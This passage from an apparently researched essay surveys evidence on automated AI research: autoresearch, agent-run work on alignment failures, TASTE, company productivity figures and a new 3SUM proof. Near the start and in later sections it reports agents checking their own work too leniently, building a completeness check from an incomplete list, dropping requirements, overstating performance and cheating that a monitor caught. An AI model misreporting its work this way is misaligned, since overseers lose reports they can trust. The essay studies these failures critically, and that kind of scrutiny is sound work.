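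Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the agents' logs. In 58, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, left four planned experiments off the list it used to launch the runs. It then built its completeness check from the same list, so the check reported 41 out of 41 runs finished.

In 34 of the logs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and carried on anyway, as the TabPFN agent had. GPT-5.6 Sol was supposed to develop a better method for a materials science problem. It acknowledged that its method needed too much data and did worse than the baseline on all three materials used to test whether it would transfer. It had no deadline, but it stopped working on the method and wrote the paper.

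## Automated experiment loops in use

Agents are already useful for improving a score when they don't also have to write a paper. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an independent researcher and founding employee of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that keeps an agent working on a training script overnight. Cai and colleagues later used autoresearch as one of their tests.

### Autoresearch

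Three files matter in Karpathy (2026), *autoresearch*. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains a small language model and its training program, and the agent may change anything in it, from the learning rate to the network design. The third is a page of plain-text instructions, the only file the person edits.

The agent changes the training file, trains for five minutes and reads the loss on validation text. It keeps the change if the loss has fallen and otherwise discards it. The loss is measured in bits per byte of text, so losses remain comparable even if the agent changes how the text is split into tokens. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

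Kahn (2026) writes in *The Karpathy Loop* that in Karpathy's own two-day run, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, and its training time fell by 11%. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports a drop from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

Autoresearch's loop is almost the same as MLGym's. Both start from a working program with one score and a time limit on each training run, and both are Level 1 tasks on MLGym's scale. But autoresearch doesn't have MLGym's 50-step limit, and its rule for discarding changes prevents a common MLGym failure, in which an agent found a good program and then submitted a worse one.

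Testing 700 changes against the same validation text will let some pass by chance. The larger model is a good check on this, since changes that only got lucky on the small model would not have made the larger one train faster. But the 11% speedup is the combined effect of 20 changes, and some of them may do nothing. The five-minute limit also favours changes that help early in training over those that help later.

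Critics told Karpathy that this was AutoML, a family of methods that companies have used for years to search automatically for better network designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older searches were far weaker because they could not write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments as a language model does. Those abilities do expand what the search can try, but finding out whether it finds more improvements per hour of computing would require running both methods on the same budget.

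In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related public project, and training time fell again, to 1.65 hours. The agent mostly tuned settings, but it also wrote some new network components, a few of which helped. Those ideas came from the other project, so the work was good engineering with known methods.

METR (2026) lists autoresearch among the anecdotes about agents speeding up AI research. METR is more interested in public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, where one can compare the agents' contributions with years of human progress on the same task.

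### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied a loop of this kind to AI safety as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose ten *alignment failures*, which are model behaviours that developers don't want, and which public benchmarks already measure. Examples include sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and deception, which means stating something the model has internally represented as false.

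For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of earlier work and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A separate copy of Claude then read the code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and posted the score for the other agents to build on.

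A method's score on each benchmark is its improvement over the original model, divided by the improvement needed for a perfect score. The total is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, and it is zero if the method fails to improve the model's score on any of them.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are stronger evidence of progress than a high score on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing for.

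The comparison with people is weaker. Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the human ideas on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement, and the human ideas achieved 20%.

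But the researchers could not test an idea and revise it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero. The scoring rule gives zero to an idea that greatly improves two benchmarks but slightly worsens a third. Anyone who saw that result would try to repair the idea, and the agents saw such results all the time.

The agents also had more chances to score well by luck, with roughly 150 scored methods per failure compared with about four human ideas. If all the methods were equally good, luck alone would put the best of 150 about 1.6 standard deviations above the best of four. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. It shows that a search with feedback beats a set of first guesses, which is useful because an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

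The agents mostly used known methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals followed one published approach, in which the model learns from its own better answers. Two further runs accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose well above those of the human ideas, and their scores stayed about as high. On a broader audit, though, one of the two novel methods did much better and the other did worse. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction.

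The fixes probably also weakened the models' ability to follow precise instructions, which the summary figures don't show. The check on general abilities rejected a method only if the drop was too large to be chance, which on these tests meant more than about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but chance probably doesn't explain why all ten methods got worse.

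A monitor that checked the logs afterwards found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had retrained the same model to try to get a better score by chance, as the agents did in InnovationEval. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

In a further experiment, closer to what an AI company would want, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. The audit covers only the ten failures, so it can't show whether the version trained on Sonnet 5's data would behave well in other situations.

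In an earlier Anthropic project, agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had recovered 23% of the gap between weak and ideal supervision in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### Choosing without an experiment

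In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose, without running experiments, the better of two AI safety proposals that no one had yet tried.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

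Guessing would score 50%, and each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 scored higher, 69%, on the 74 pairs whose two proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it agreed with the experts on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues see some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question.

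The human preferences are also a weak standard. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions and filtering, so the 77% applies to unusually clear cases. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the experts could still be right.

Even taken at face value, TASTE's results are compatible with the success of the automated alignment researchers, because an agent that can test its ideas doesn't have to be good at ranking them. In Karpathy's run, about one experiment in 35 produced an improvement. At five minutes each, 35 experiments take about three hours, but 35 six-month projects would take more than 17 years. Somebody planning six-month projects therefore needs to judge in advance which ones are promising, which is the ability TASTE is meant to measure.

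The loops also depend on people for the test itself. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three hours and $200 to build a cheap test that ranks models as 14 established benchmarks do. The best agent's test put about 75% of pairs of models in the right order. The highest possible score was 91%, because the benchmarks disagree with one another, and a simple sample of 120 public tasks, with quotas set by people, scored 68%. The best agents therefore beat a crude human design, though each had only one attempt. A loop that relied on such a test would still often keep the wrong version.

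Agents are also careless with their own tests. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had agents write programs that play games. The agents were given no scores during development and had to measure performance themselves. They often investigated problems well. One agent noticed that a StarCraft II win had nearly run out of time, added instrumentation, and found that its army wandered because the program kept no record of enemy buildings. But on a simpler game, agents ended 65 of the 91 sessions they chose to end without a final test on any new starting position, and 18 of 21 final claims about performance were too high. When Huang and Xiao supplied fresh test cases midway without changing the model, success rose by 12.4 points, with gains in all nine completed comparisons.

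### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on AI's share of their own research, Anthropic in *When AI builds itself* (June) and OpenAI in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The figures come from very different kinds of evidence.

| Company | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday | running time of agents |
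| OpenAI | most experiments per researcher since January 2025 | a count |
| OpenAI | human intervention in over half of successful 4-to-8-hour tasks | an AI classifier that read the sessions |
| Anthropic | 8 times as much merged code per engineer per day as in 2024 | a count of lines |
| Anthropic | a small training program made 52 times faster | a timed test |
| Anthropic | 76% success on the most open-ended coding tasks | Claude's judgement of the sessions |
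| Anthropic | about 4 times as much output per person | the median guess of 130 staff |

The counts and timings are the most reliable of these figures, but they don't measure research progress. An agent's eight-hour run time doesn't show how much useful work it did. OpenAI's computing power grew along with its number of experiments, which may explain part of the increase. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the 52-fold speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left. The 52-fold result is more useful when compared with others on the same test. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one.

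The fourfold figure is only an opinion. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

Even a correct figure for coding says little about the whole, because the slow parts of a job limit the rest. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a research team's time. Making it eight times as fast speeds up the team by a factor of about 1.5. Anthropic has run into this already, and human review of code has become a bottleneck there.

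Much of the disagreement about research judgement comes down to the same formula. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5%, automating everything else could speed up research 20-fold. If deciding what to do and working out what results mean make up 30% of the work, the limit is a 3.3-fold speedup. Neither company's account includes a measurement of the share.

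Anthropic tried to measure models' judgement using 129 moments when a researcher's next step had led a session astray. It showed models the work up to that point and had Claude judge whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Mythos Preview's step won 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. That rise is encouraging, but the 64% doesn't mean that Claude chooses better than Anthropic's researchers, because the test used only moments when the researcher had gone wrong. In a footnote, Anthropic reports that the models won only about 20% of the time on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well.

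Both companies sell the agents they describe, and they chose which figures to publish. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and reported that month that it had succeeded, by its own measurements. Anthropic's account appeared as the company was preparing to go public, as Fortune (2026) noted. Both accounts also include unflattering facts, such as the footnote above and OpenAI's statement that high-level planning is a minimal fraction of what its agents write. These admissions are more credible than the headline numbers. However, a count of text would always make planning look small, because a decision to drop a project takes a sentence while a training program takes hundreds of lines.

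### Research tasks without a measure

OpenAI classified its agents' work using the task list in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into six phases and more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 (no use of AI) to 5 (AI does it alone) and calls the ratings quite subjective. The list is useful even without the ratings because it shows how much of AI research existing measurements miss.

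| Phase | Examples | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | what to work on, what to continue | agreement with experts, on small samples |
| Design | research ideas, technical plans | tests against published methods |
| Build | code, datasets | many benchmarks, and counts of merged code |
| Run | training runs, hardware, serving | benchmarks for small runs, company anecdotes for large ones |
| Analyze | what an experiment or a model shows | expert reviews, checks of papers against logs |
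| Communicate | findings, feedback, decisions | error counts in papers, little on the rest |

The best evidence is about building and small-scale running, where a program can score the results. For deciding which projects to pursue, nothing here measures whether an agent's choices would turn out better than people's. Success at running a large cluster would be easy to score, but outsiders don't have one to test on. Anthropic says Claude took about two hours to trace a crash in tens of thousands of training jobs to one debugging setting, which would take a person two or three days. The case is impressive but may not be typical, because companies choose their best cases to publish.

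Epoch AI warns of *streetlighting*, extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. The steep curves in the companies' accounts are mostly for code and well-specified tasks, so they could keep rising while performance on unmeasured tasks stays flat. Agents might also get better at choosing projects for a year before anyone measured the improvement.

### New proofs

Language models can produce original ideas in mathematics, even if agents mostly recombine known methods in machine learning. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions of theoretical computer science. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model found the proof, and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

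The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. A simple program needs about *n*² steps, and theorists had assumed that no program could lower the exponent. They had assumed the same about the *n*³ steps for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring overhead, so nobody will use the method for speed. But theorists had relied on these assumptions for years, for instance to argue that comparing two tree-shaped structures must be slow unless the shortest-routes problem has a faster solution, which it now does.

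The model may have drawn on known techniques, but it can't have reproduced a known answer, because researchers in the field had been working on the opposite assumption. Agents' shortcomings in machine learning therefore don't come from a lack of originality as such.

Perhaps the difference is that checking a proof takes little compute and gives a definite answer, since each step either follows or doesn't. No experiment here tests this hypothesis directly. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared within the same month. A new training method, by contrast, may need thousands of GPU-hours to test, its score depends partly on luck, and it may stop working on a larger model. Easy checking would let a model make a thousand bad attempts at a proof and keep the one that works. It would also have given the model far more practice with reliable rewards during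 training.

Some evidence points the other way. Gemini did not match the best human method on a complicated deep-learning task in MLS-Bench, even when given many more attempts with quick feedback. In InnovationEval, agents achieved at most 15% of a published method's gain, and Owen and Bye found that carrying out a known idea was itself a bottleneck.

There are also more ordinary explanations. The proof came from an unreleased model, which may simply be stronger than the ones in the machine-learning tests. It is also a published success, and the number of failed attempts on other problems is unknown, whereas InnovationEval gave its agents one problem and reported the outcome, whatever it was. A fair test would give one model both kinds of problem, count every attempt, and vary how hard it is to check a result reliably. If the hypothesis is right, the same model should invent more in machine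 learning when it can find out within minutes, and with little noise, whether a new method will still work on a large model. Autoresearch gives results within minutes, but they don't reliably predict whether a method will work at that scale.
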